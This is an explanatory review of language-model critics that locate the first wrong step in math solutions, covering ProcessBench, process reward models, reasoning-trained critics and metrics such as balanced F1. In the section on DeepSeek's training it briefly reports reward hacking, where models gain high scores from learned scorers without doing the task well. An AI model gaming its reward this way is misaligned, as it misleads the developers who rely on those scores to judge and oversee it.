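# How reasoning-trained models changed performance as critics of others' solutions

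## Finding the first flawed step in someone else's solution

A critic is a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that reads a problem and someone else's worked solution and judges whether the solution is sound. The solution usually comes from another language model, called the generator. Much of the research on critics uses mathematics, where solutions come in steps and trained people can usually agree on whether a step is right. The harder version of the task also requires the critic to identify the first wrong step.

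Researchers have used several kinds of model to find the first flawed step. A chat model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, follows instructions but has not been trained to reason at length before it answers. A reasoning-trained model, such as OpenAI's o1-mini or DeepSeek-R1, writes a long chain of reasoning first. Developers train it to do this by reinforcement learning (rewarding attempts that succeed) or by using the output of another such model as training data. Developers train a step scorer, which the literature calls a process reward model (PRM), to give each step of a solution a correctness score. *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of the field by Wu (2025), contrasts the PRM with the outcome reward model, which judges an answer as a whole.

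The most immediate use for a good critic is training other models. Many reasoning models learned from problems with a short final answer, which a program can compare with the known one. This check takes little compute, but it passes any solution that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning, and it cannot handle a proof, which has no final answer to compare. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hard2Verify* that human experts cannot read every attempt a model makes during training. Training on open-ended problems therefore needs an automatic checker of steps, and the checker's quality limits how good the training can be.

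The other main motive is supervising AI systems. People will need help overseeing systems whose work is too difficult for them to check unaided, a problem known as scalable oversight, and *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents automatic error-finding as one form of that help. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) adds that feedback on individual steps is easier for people to interpret than a single score and directly rewards a model for reasoning that humans endorse. The need has grown since then because AI systems now write long proofs, some for problems that had been open for years. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes checking those proofs as an emerging bottleneck.

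### The task and a worked example

The usual statement of the task comes from Zheng and colleagues. The critic receives a problem P and a solution with steps s0 to s(n−1). It must return the index i of the first step that contains an error, or −1 if every step is correct. Counting starts at zero, so "step 2" is the third step.

One case in their collection asks for the integer n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small chat model, wrote the solution, which begins like this in condensed form:

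- Step 0: Cosine has a period of 360°, so cos(θ + 360°k) = cos θ for any integer k.
- Step 1: 568 − 360 = 208, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
- Step 2: Cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos(180° − θ), and therefore cos 208° = cos(−28°).
- Step 3: Cosine is an even function, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°.

Steps 0 and 1 are right. Step 2 relies on a false identity, since cos(180° − θ) equals −cos θ. Testing one angle shows the error, because cos 30° is about 0.87 while cos 150° is about −0.87. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning-trained model from Alibaba's Qwen team, tested this angle in a critique that Zheng and colleagues reproduce, and it correctly returned 2. Step 3 validly uses the fact that cosine is even, but it carries forward a value with the wrong sign and so reaches n = 28 instead of 152. A critic that solved the problem itself could reject the solution for its wrong answer, but it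 would still have to read the steps to find the first error.

Step 3 shows why the first error is the usual target. Once a solution contains a mistake, later steps may apply valid rules to a false premise, and there is no agreed way to call those steps right or wrong. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) avoids this problem by labelling opening stretches of a solution instead of single steps. If a stretch contains an error, every longer stretch contains it too, so the position of the first error determines every label. Lightman and colleagues, whose annotators produced some 800,000 step labels for the PRM800K dataset, also had practical reasons to stop at the first mistake. When the final answer can't be easily checked, deciding whether a solution is correct already means looking for its first mistake, so recording the position takes little extra work. The convention suits finished solutions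 better than rough working in which a model goes wrong and then recovers. For rough working, *Beyond the First Error* (2025) proposes counting a later step as correct if it repairs the mistake or makes an error-free new start.

What counts as a flaw is partly a matter of convention, so the same verdict on a step can be right on one benchmark (a standard test set) and wrong on another. Zheng and colleagues count miscalculations, invalid deductions and misunderstood concepts, and they count missing conditions or justifications only when these affect the solution's validity. They otherwise left the decision to their annotators' expertise. Pandit and colleagues are stricter. Their experts gave no credit to a step that invoked a result without stating and applying it properly, and they also marked down any step that depended on an earlier mistake. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues take their labels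 from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and warn that these labels can differ from ProcessBench's on steps that are true but poorly justified.

### The ProcessBench collection

ProcessBench contains 3,400 cases, with problems from the test sets of four public collections: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (competition problems), and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (both up to Olympiad level). Twelve Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, wrote the solutions. The errors are mistakes these models made while trying to solve the problems, rather than planted ones. Because the models divided their text very unevenly, ProcessBench used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to split each solution into steps of comparable size, and dropped any solution whose final answer changed in the process. The set is balanced by final answer, with 200 right and 200 wrong answers from GSM8K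 and 500 of each from every other collection.

The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics and had to pass an examination first, but they hesitated over the harder problems when they were unsure how to approach them. The team therefore gave them the reference solutions and answers, which a critic often lacks, and told them to still go through the presented solution step by step. Three annotators initially looked at each solution. If they disagreed, the team brought in a fourth and then a fifth, until three people had given the same answer. The team discarded the solutions for which five people could not produce such a majority, about 30% of the total. It also removed a few cases, under 1%, in which the annotators found no error although the final answer was wrong.

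| Source of problems | Flawed solutions | Sound solutions | Flawed, among those with a right final answer | First three annotators agreed (flawed / sound) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 207 | 193 | 3.5% | 66.7% / 95.9% |
| MATH | 594 | 406 | 18.8% | 59.4% / 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 661 | 339 | 32.2% | 52.8% / 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 759 | 241 | 51.8% | 47.8% / 80.1% |

The fourth column shows that more than half of the Omni-MATH solutions with a right final answer contained a flawed step, which is a serious problem for any training method that rewards final answers alone. The last column is a reason for caution about the labels, because experts found it much harder to agree on where a solution fails than to agree that a sound one has no errors. These figures cover only the solutions on which they eventually agreed. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some labels may still be wrong, particularly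 at Olympiad level, and that the discarded solutions may have involved the most challenging problems. ProcessBench is therefore probably somewhat easier than a random sample of the same solutions would have been. The solutions are also short, at five to nine steps on average, and come from models of 2024 or earlier. Researchers still use the benchmark, however. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues ran Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol on all 3,400 cases for their October 2026 paper.

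### Scoring a critic

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, separate the ways in which a critic can fail. It can accept a flawed solution, which is a miss. It can reject a sound one, which is a false alarm. It can also reject a flawed solution but blame the wrong step. Keeping these apart takes three rates:

- The catch rate is the share of flawed solutions that the critic flags as flawed.
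- The location rate is the share of flawed solutions in which the critic names the right first flawed step.
- The acceptance rate is the share of sound solutions that the critic accepts.

In the cosine example, a critic that returned 3 would raise the catch rate but not the location rate, so the location rate can never exceed the catch rate. Where a benchmark labels every step, researchers compute catch and acceptance rates over steps in the same way. Finding the first error also seems to be harder than labelling steps in general. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a test that uses records of AI agents using software tools, the strongest model, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but got the first error right only 65.8% of the time. The suggested explanation is that an early mistake causes later ones, which are easier to recognise than the first.

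Most papers on the task condense a critic's performance into one number, the balanced F1:

balanced F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

Here a is the critic's accuracy on flawed solutions (on ProcessBench, the location rate) and b is its accuracy on sound ones (the acceptance rate). The formula gives their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower value. A critic that accepts everything has a = 0 and b = 100, so it scores 0, while an ordinary average would give it 50. A critic with 95% on sound solutions and 40% on flawed ones scores 2 × 40 × 95 / 135, or about 56, against an ordinary average of 67.5. Plain accuracy would be even worse, because it depends on the mix of cases. A critic that accepts everything would score 35% on ProcessBench, where 1,179 of the 3,400 solutions are sound, and 90% on a collection where nine out of ten were.

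Models can fail at this task by missing errors or by rejecting sound solutions. When Zheng and colleagues tested chat models on the OlympiadBench cases in 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct accepted 91.7% of sound solutions but located 7.7% of errors, for a balanced F1 of 14.2. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct located 32.4% of errors but accepted 1.5% of sound solutions, for a score of 2.8.

Because the balanced F1 is symmetric, a score of 56 could belong to a critic that misses most errors or to one that rejects most correct solutions, and these would be useful for quite different things. The score also depends heavily on whether a benchmark asks for the location of the error. A critic that tossed a coin over each solution would score 50 if it only had to flag the flawed ones. If it also had to name the flawed step, and picked one of eight at random, it would locate about 6% of the errors and its balanced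 F1 would be about 11. Scores for flagging errors are therefore not directly comparable with scores for locating them.

Some of critics' apparent false alarms are real errors that human graders missed. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) manually rechecked proofs that human graders had passed but critics had rejected. Of 20 such rejections by GPT-5, nine identified a critical problem that the graders had overlooked, nine concerned minor slips, and two were baseless. For the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 were baseless. Measured acceptance rates may therefore understate how well the strongest critics do, though this was a small sample from a single set of Olympiad-level proofs.

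### Terms that change meaning between papers

The original papers differ in how they use "positive" and "negative". Some call a sound solution positive, while others call an error positive. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) uses "positive" for an error, on the same benchmark for which Pandit and colleagues had used it for a sound solution. The terms in the left-hand column below each have one meaning and replace the papers' own terms from here on.

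| Term used here | What happened | Pandit and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues, Huang and colleagues | Barkallah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch | Critic flags a flawed item | True negative | True positive |
| Miss | Critic accepts a flawed item | False positive | False negative |
| Acceptance | Critic accepts a sound item | True positive | True negative |
| False alarm | Critic rejects a sound item | False negative | False positive |

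Huang and colleagues use "false negative" for a correct proof that the critic rejects, while Barkallah and colleagues use it for a flawed proof that the critic accepts. The difference can easily mislead readers, because both papers study running a critic several times and rejecting a proof if any run objects. Extra runs make the critic miss fewer flaws but raise more false alarms, so false negatives increase under the first definition and decrease under the second. Lightman and colleagues use "false positive" in yet another way, for a solution that reaches the right answer by wrong reasoning.

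"F1" is also ambiguous. In most of machine learning, it combines precision and recall. If errors are the positives, precision is the share of flagged items that are flawed, and recall is the catch rate. Zheng and colleagues used "F1" for the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, and Pandit and colleagues later added the word "balanced" to distinguish this measure from the usual one.

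## How step scorers, chat models and reasoning models each reach a verdict

A step scorer processes the cosine solution in a single pass and generates no text. Developers build one by replacing a language model's last layer, which predicts the next token (a short piece of text), with a small classifier. In the scorer that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K, the classifier takes the model's internal state at the line break after each step and returns the probability that the step is correct. The score for step 2 therefore depends only on the problem and steps 0 to 2.

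Suppose the scores for steps 0 to 3 were 0.98, 0.96, 0.21 and 0.34. With a threshold of 0.5, steps 0 and 1 are labeled correct and steps 2 and 3 flawed. The answer is the index of the first step below the threshold, which is 2, so the score for step 3 doesn't affect it. If every step had scored above 0.5, the answer would have been −1.

Real scores are often less clear-cut. *Math-Shepherd* (Shao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) shows its scorer's output for a Hungarian exam question about an arithmetic sequence that starts at 18. One solution gives the sum of the first six terms as 90 + 15d, when it should be 108 + 15d. The scorer gave that step 0.53 and later steps that depend on it 0.38. The score drops in the right place, but a threshold of 0.5 would pass the faulty step and flag a later one. For scorers without a natural cut-off, Zheng and colleagues used the threshold that worked best on GSM8K.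 Choosing the best threshold for each collection raised the balanced F1 of one such scorer, Skywork-PRM-7B, only from 22.9 to 27.1 on OlympiadBench, so most of its errors had another cause.

### Training a step scorer

The usual training loss is binary cross-entropy, summed over the steps of a solution:

L = −Σ [ yᵢ log rᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − rᵢ) ]

Here rᵢ is the score for step i, and yᵢ is its label, 1 for a correct step and 0 for a flawed one. A flawed step with a score of 0.21 adds −log 0.79, or about 0.24, to the loss. The same step with a score of 0.90 would add 2.30, so confident mistakes increase the loss the most.

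Developers often drop the steps after the first error, and the loss is then the negative logarithm of the probability that the scorer gives to the true position of the first error. In the cosine example, the scorer's probability that step 2 is the first error is 0.98 × 0.96 × 0.79, or about 0.74, and the loss over steps 0 to 2 is the negative logarithm of that product. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) states the training objective as maximising this probability.

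The labels can come from people, as in PRM800K, which marks each step as good, neutral or bad. Zheng and colleagues counted neutral steps as correct. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) includes code that keeps all three classes, but Shao and colleagues found little difference between using two classes and using three.

Human marking is expensive, so Shao and colleagues replaced it with a procedure that needs only the known final answer. A second model, the completer, writes several continuations from each step, and a program checks how many reach the right answer. The step's "soft" label is the share that do, and its "hard" label is 1 if any do and 0 otherwise. With eight continuations per step, the team labelled around 440,000 solutions. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) needs fewer continuations because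 it uses a binary search. If a continuation from the middle of a solution succeeds, the search moves to the second half, and otherwise to the first. A 16-step solution then needs about four rounds of continuations instead of 16.

### Why continuations mislabel steps

Continuations measure whether the completer can still reach the right answer, not whether the step is true. Suppose the completer takes over the cosine solution after step 2, which falsely claims that cos 208° = cos(−28°). Seven continuations might use this claim and finish with n = 28. If the eighth goes back to 208° and finds the right answer, n = 152, the hard label for step 2 is "correct".

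The problem is worse when a flawed solution still ends correctly. If step 3 had contained a second mistake, cos(−28°) = −cos 28°, the two sign errors would have canceled and the solution would have reached 152. Any continuation that repeated the second mistake would then count as evidence that the first was correct. Flawed solutions with correct answers are common on hard problems, as the Omni-MATH figures in ProcessBench show. Conversely, a sound step gets a label of 0 when the problem is too difficult for the completer, because no continuation succeeds.

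Shao and colleagues checked their labels against 160 GSM8K steps that they had marked by hand. The hard labels were 86% accurate with four continuations per step but less accurate with more, probably because extra continuations make it more likely that one will reach the right answer despite a flawed step. GSM8K is also a favourable test, since few right answers to its problems are reached through flawed steps.

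Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared sources of labels in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They trained the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, on four sets of labels and tested the resulting scorers on ProcessBench. A chat model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, produced one of the sets by judging each step.

| Source of training labels | Solutions | GSM8K: location / acceptance rate | OlympiadBench: location / acceptance rate | Average balanced F1, all four collections |
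|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human marking (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 53.1 / 95.3 | 35.7 / 87.3 | 56.5 |
| Judgements by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 860,000 | 44.0 / 99.0 | 24.7 / 97.1 | 46.5 |
| Continuations (Zhang and colleagues) | 860,000 | 62.3 / 91.2 | 12.7 / 41.3 | 40.1 |
| Continuations (Shao and colleagues) | 440,000 | 46.4 / 95.9 | 7.4 / 93.8 | 28.9 |

The scorer trained on human labels did best overall, even though it had the least training data and its labels cover only MATH problems. The scorer trained on Zhang and colleagues' continuation labels scored highest on GSM8K but did badly on Olympiad problems, where it rejected more than half of the sound solutions. The scorer trained on Shao and colleagues' labels accepted nearly every solution to the Olympiad problems. It was especially weak on the 259 Omni-MATH solutions that reach a right answer through a flawed step, locating the error in 1.2%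 of them, compared with 28.2% for the scorer trained on human labels.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that continuation labels turn a step scorer into a value model, which predicts future success. *SCAN* (2025) argues more specifically that such a scorer learns how likely the particular completer that produced its labels is to succeed. This would also explain an apparent conflict in the evidence. Shao and colleagues reported that scorers trained on their labels beat those trained on PRM800K at picking the best of many solutions to MATH problems. Success at this task depends only on the final answer, so a scorer can tolerate bad steps that lead to a correct answer without doing worse. Zhang and colleagues also found that several published scorers, including Shao and colleagues', gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions, which suggests that they were judging the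 answer more than the steps before it.

Two methods can improve the labels. Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions where the continuations and a chat model's judgement placed the error at the same step, which was about 40% of the data in their first trial. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a 7-billion-parameter scorer built this way, reached an average balanced F1 of 73.5. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) uses a language model to check whether the successful continuations had to correct the step in question. In the cosine example, the continuation that went back to 208° would then count against step 2.

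### How a chat model judges the same solution

A chat model can act as a critic without a new layer or special training. Zheng and colleagues gave each model a problem and a solution split into numbered paragraphs. They asked it to review each paragraph, then give the index of the earliest error as if it were the answer to a maths problem. The model outputs a critique, usually short, followed by the index.

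Unlike a step scorer, a critic that writes can work out an intermediate result and use it later, because each token becomes part of the input for the next. But a short critique may give step 2 only a sentence or two. If those sentences restate the false identity and approve it, the critique normally moves on to step 3, and the error goes unnoticed.

### Anatomy of a reasoning critique

The critique by QwQ-32B-Preview that Zheng and colleagues published shows what a reasoning-trained model does with the same prompt. It passes steps 0 and 1 quickly, restating the period of cosine and repeating the subtraction 568 − 360 = 208. Most of the text concerns step 2, and it proceeds roughly as follows:

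1. It restates the claim that cos θ = cos(180° − θ) and then asks, "Wait a minute, is that correct?"
2. It recalls two true identities, cos(−θ) = cos θ and cos(360° − θ) = cos θ, neither of which matches the claim.
3. It notes that 208° lies in the third quadrant, where cosine is negative.
4. It recalls that cos(180° + θ) = −cos θ but dismisses this as not directly applicable.
5. It tries θ = 30° and finds that the two sides of the claimed identity have opposite signs.
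6. It states the correct identity, cos(180° − θ) = −cos θ, and returns 2.

The critique reaches the right verdict, but its reasoning is untidy. The identity it dismisses at the fourth point does apply, since 208 = 180 + 28, and gives cos 208° = −cos 28° immediately. The critique also never explains the solution's mistake. Cosine is symmetric about 180°, as the solution says, but that symmetry gives cos(360° − θ) = cos θ, which the critique had already written down. The verdict still holds because the numerical test found a counterexample, and one counterexample is enough to refute an identity.

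The critique stops at the first error and never calculates the correct answer, 152. It reaches its verdict by checking steps, although reasoning-trained critics can also solve the problem themselves and compare answers. Zheng and colleagues present this critique as an illustration, so it can't show how often critiques take this form.

A critic can question a step and still accept it. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a critique by ThinkPRM-14B, a reasoning-trained model further trained to label steps. Theצsolution being checked is correct and concerns cutting a unit cube from the corner of a 4 × 2 × 2 block. The critique questions the claim that the cut leaves the surface area unchanged, counts three faces lost and three gained, and accepts the step.

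A critique can be long without being careful. Khalifa and colleagues tested R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, as a critic on ProcessBench. Its accurate critiques were mostly under 3,000 tokens, while the lengths of its inaccurate ones were spread more evenly, with a spike at 7,000 to 8,000 tokens. Many of the longest critiques repeated themselves or hit the length limit before reaching a verdict.

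### Computation and explanation

A step scorer does the same amount of computation for each token it reads, whether the token is in step 0, which states a textbook fact, or step 2, which needs a test. It has to detect the false identity from its internal state in a single pass, without writing down that cos 150° is negative. A written critique can be short where a step is obvious and long where it is doubtful, as QwQ's was. Chat models can also vary the length of their critiques this way, but they do so less. Long critiques take time and computing power, and a scorer uses much less of both, which matters when a developer has to check millions of steps.

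A score of 0.21 shows a user where to look, but not whether the problem might be a slip in arithmetic, a false identity or just an unfamiliar style. A written critique includes reasons the user can check, so someone who doubts QwQ's verdict can test it by putting 30° into a calculator. But Wu notes that critiques, unlike scores, may need extra processing before a training algorithm can use them.

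The tone of a critique deserves less trust than its calculations. DeepSeek's training report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), says the company deliberately gave the model's reasoning a conversational, first-person style because users find it engaging, and warns that this style may lead to unwarranted trust. A "wait" or a "hmm" is therefore weak evidence that a critic has examined a step properly.

### What reasoning training rewards

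DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone. The model wrote 16 attempts at each problem. An attempt earned one reward if its final answer was right and another if it placed its reasoning between the required markers. The training did not reward or penalise individual steps.

The training algorithm then compared each attempt with the others on the same problem:

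Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose all 16 attempts had the right format and four had the right answer. The correct attempts would get A = +1.73 and the others −0.58. Training makes the text of attempts with a positive A more likely and the text of those with a negative A less likely. The same A applies to the whole attempt, so if the model corrects a mistake halfway through and reaches the right answer, training reinforces the checking along with everything else.

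During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also changed in ways that training did not specifically reward. They grew much longer, the model began to re-examine its work and try alternative approaches, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly.

DeepSeek rewarded answers instead of steps because it wanted to avoid learned scorers for reasoning tasks. In large-scale training, models find ways to earn high scores from them without doing the task well. *VeriGate* (2026) gives the same warning about step scorers in particular. A check against a known answer is harder to exploit, but it restricts the choice of problems. The 26,000 maths questions used for DeepSeek's released model, R1, include no proofs.

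DeepSeek's chat model was also rewarded for correct answers to maths problems, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), so rewarding final answers is not enough to make a reasoning model. The amount of this training and the length allowed for each attempt probably make the difference. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per attempt that was later raised to 65,536.

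Skill at criticism is mostly a by-product of this kind of training. The model works on its own solutions, and no reward depends on finding the first error in someone else's work or on accepting a sound solution. The skill carries over because the same operations are useful in both tasks. For example, the model can test a trigonometric identity by substituting 30° equally well whether it has just written the identity or read it in the prompt.

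Some of DeepSeek-R1's training was closer to criticism. It included 8,000 bug-fixing tasks that required the model to find and repair a defect in existing code, though the reward depended on whether the repaired code passed its tests. Before reinforcement learning, DeepSeek also trained the model on thousands of examples of reasoning that included reflection and verification, so these behaviors did not come from reinforcement learning alone.

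Khalifa and colleagues found that reasoning-trained models asked to check a solution sometimes tried to solve the problem from scratch and never gave a verdict in the required form. They think this behaviour probably comes from the models' training, which emphasises solving problems.

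## How much reasoning-trained models gained on short solutions

When Zheng and colleagues released ProcessBench in December 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini scored highest of the critics they tested, with an average balanced F1 of 87.9 over the four collections. QwQ-32B-Preview, the only other reasoning-trained model tested, came second with 71.5. The best chat model, GPT-4o, scored 61.9, and the best step scorer, which the team had trained on PRM800K, scored 56.5. These models are now two years old, so their scores are mainly useful for comparing the three kinds of critic.

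| Critic (balanced F1, December 2024) | Kind | Critiques per solution | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Reasoning-trained | 1 | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Reasoning-trained | 8 | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 1 | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Chat | 8 | 76.2 | 61.8 | 54.6 | 52.2 | 61.2 |
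| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Chat | 8 | 65.6 | 53.1 | 40.0 | 38.3 | 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Step scorer | None | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | Step scorer | None | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 42.1 |

Where a critic wrote eight critiques, the most common answer among them counted as its verdict.

Every critic did worse on harder problems, but by very different amounts. Between GSM8K and Omni-MATH, o1-mini lost 11 points, GPT-4o lost 26, and Skywork-PRM-7B, a step scorer, lost 50. o1-mini's lead over GPT-4o therefore grew from 14 points on GSM8K to 29 on Omni-MATH, and was 36 on OlympiadBench. Step scorers don't always drop as much as Skywork's did, since the one trained on PRM800K lost 24 points, about as many as GPT-4o.

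QwQ led GPT-4o by 9 points on GSM8K and by 8 on the harder Omni-MATH, so its scores don't support the idea that reasoning training matters most on hard problems. QwQ's own score fell 27 points between the two benchmarks. Only o1-mini held up well as the problems got harder, and OpenAI has published too little about that model's training to explain why.

### Comparing models with a shared base

GPT-4o and o1-mini may differ in size, training data and other respects, so the gap between them could have several causes. A fairer comparison is between a chat model and a reasoning-trained model built from the same base model, which is a network trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions.

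Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and QwQ-32B-Preview are the closest to such a pair in the 2024 results. Both have 32 billion parameters and come from Alibaba's Qwen team, which appears to have developed QwQ from Qwen2.5-32B, although Zheng and colleagues do not confirm this. QwQ's average was 22 points higher, and it led by 18 to 26 points on each collection. For comparison, the 72-billion-parameter chat model averaged 12 points higher than the 32-billion-parameter one.

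*OPV* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tested a second pair, the chat model DeepSeek-V3-0324 and the reasoning-trained DeepSeek-R1-0528, which DeepSeek built from the same base. Each model critiqued every ProcessBench solution eight times without seeing the reference answer, and the majority verdict counted. The chat model returned exactly the right index on 72.1% of all solutions and the reasoning model on 83.2%, a gain of 11 points. I use this measure because the paper's F1 combines precision and recall on sound solutions, so it isn't comparable with balanced F1. On the same measure, the 2024 figures work out to about 53% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and 68% for QwQ, a gain of 15 points.

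Training on another model's reasoning also seems to help. DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Qwen-32B by training Qwen2.5-32B on text written by DeepSeek-R1, and Wu and colleagues measured its accuracy at 75.8%. That is 23 percentage points above Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, though the two figures come from different studies with different prompts.

These pairs are good evidence that reasoning training improves critics, but they can't isolate its effect. Developers change other parts of the training at the same time, and DeepSeek's chat models had already received some reinforcement learning on maths problems. Neither study switched reasoning on and off within a single model, which would remove most of these differences.

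Better problem-solving alone does not explain the gain. Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a model specialised for mathematics, scored 45.5 as a critic in 2024, while the general chat model of the same size scored 61.2. Averaged over the four collections, the mathematics model accepted 96% of sound solutions but located only 31% of errors.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested the point more directly in October 2026. They further trained Qwen3-4B, a small model that already reasons at length, with reinforcement learning on NuminaMath problems, rewarding correct final answers. Its accuracy on held-out problems of the same kind rose from 30.0% to 47.5%, but its ProcessBench score fell from 74.3 to 71.2. This result counts against the idea that any training that improves solving also improves criticism. It can't show what the model's original reasoning training contributed, because the model already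 had that training when the experiment began.

### Errors located and sound solutions rejected

The balanced F1 hides a large difference between the two reasoning-trained models of 2024. The table below averages each critic's location rate and acceptance rate over the four collections. It also includes results for a single critique under greedy decoding, in which a model always picks the most likely next token.

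| Critic (December 2024) | How the verdict was reached | Location rate | Acceptance rate | Average balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Majority of eight | 33.9 | 95.5 | 49.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Majority of eight | 69.2 | 74.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | One critique, greedy | 30.3 | 92.8 | 45.2 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | One critique, greedy | 50.2 | 48.9 | 49.1 |
| GPT-4o | One critique, greedy | 53.9 | 73.0 | 61.9 |
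| o1-mini | One critique, sampled | 81.9 | 95.1 | 87.9 |

With eight critiques each, QwQ located twice as many errors as the chat model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct but accepted far fewer sound solutions. On GSM8K, the acceptance rate for sound solutions was 95.3% with QwQ, down slightly from 97.9% with the chat model. On OlympiadBench it fell from 95.9% to 54.6%, while the share of errors located rose from 25.3% to 61.4%. QwQ avoided much of the chat model's excessive leniency but was too strict on hard problems. It had the higher balanced F1, but someone using it to filter Olympiad-level training data would have thrown away nearly half of the sound solutions.

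o1-mini shows no such trade-off. It accepted sound solutions about as often as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct did and located more than twice as many errors. It scored 28 points higher than GPT-4o at locating errors and 22 points higher at accepting sound solutions. A strong reasoning critic can therefore find more errors without raising more false alarms, although QwQ is evidence that reasoning training does not guarantee this.

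QwQ's advantage also depended heavily on voting, which raised its average by 22 points and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's by 4. QwQ led by 22 points with voting but only 4 with greedy decoding, where it trailed by about a point on OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH.

Zheng and colleagues do not explain the difference. One possibility is that many of QwQ's greedy critiques became repetitive and ended without a usable verdict, as some of R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's longest critiques did in a later study. A missing verdict counts as wrong whether the solution is flawed or sound, so it lowers both rates. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues report an extreme case in which Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, produced well-formed labels for fewer than one in five ProcessBench solutions and had a balanced F1 of 3.2.

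The usual ranking puts QwQ ahead of GPT-4o, but it compares eight critiques per solution from QwQ with one from GPT-4o. When each model wrote a single critique with greedy decoding, GPT-4o scored 61.9 and QwQ scored 49.1, although greedy decoding may understate what QwQ could do in a single attempt. The uneven number of critiques doesn't affect o1-mini's result, because it achieved the highest score with one critique per solution.

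### Better step scorers

In January 2025, a month after ProcessBench appeared, Zhang and colleagues released step scorers they had trained on filtered labels. The larger one, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scored 78.3. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 73.5, still higher than QwQ, which has more than four times as many parameters. The smaller scorer read each solution only once, while QwQ wrote eight long critiques of it.

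On average, the larger scorer located 71.4% of errors and accepted 86.7% of sound solutions, beating QwQ on both. Its score fell only 16 points from GSM8K to Omni-MATH. It still trailed o1-mini by 6 points on GSM8K and 11 on Omni-MATH.

ProcessBench contains 521 flawed solutions that reach the right answer, and earlier scorers had done especially badly on these. The larger of the new scorers located the error in about 66% of them, close to its rate of 70% for all flawed solutions. The scorer trained on PRM800K located the error in 33%. Much of the step scorers' deficit in December 2024 therefore came from their training rather than from judging a solution in one pass.

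Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) tested in *ScalePRM* whether step scorers benefit from writing out their reasons. They trained two versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on judgements by Qwen3-32B. One learned to output only a label for each step, and the other learned to write a rationale before each label. With the best training data, the label-only version scored 67.5 on ProcessBench and the rationale version scored 65.7. Both improved on the 52.2 that the same chat model scored without special training in Zheng and colleagues' test, but the rationales brought no additional benefit here. The experiment used a chat model that had learned to imitate explanations, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from the longer reasoning that reinforcement learning produces.

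### Scores since 2025 and a probable ceiling

By December 2025, Wu and colleagues considered ProcessBench saturated, meaning that strong models had little room to improve. They based this on how often critics correctly classified a solution as flawed or sound, whichever step they blamed. Without the reference answer, gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, classified 96.2% of solutions correctly, and DeepSeek-R1-0528 classified 96.0% correctly. Even the chat model DeepSeek-V3-0324 reached 91.5%.

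The paper attributes these high scores to the solutions, which all came from models that did not reason at length. Such models tend to make elementary mistakes, which are less subtle than those of newer reasoning models. Pandit and colleagues make a similar criticism and estimate that only about 10% of ProcessBench problems are open-ended. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B on solutions by GPT-5 and other strong models, mostly to proof problems. It scored 37.3, down from 78.3 on ProcessBench.

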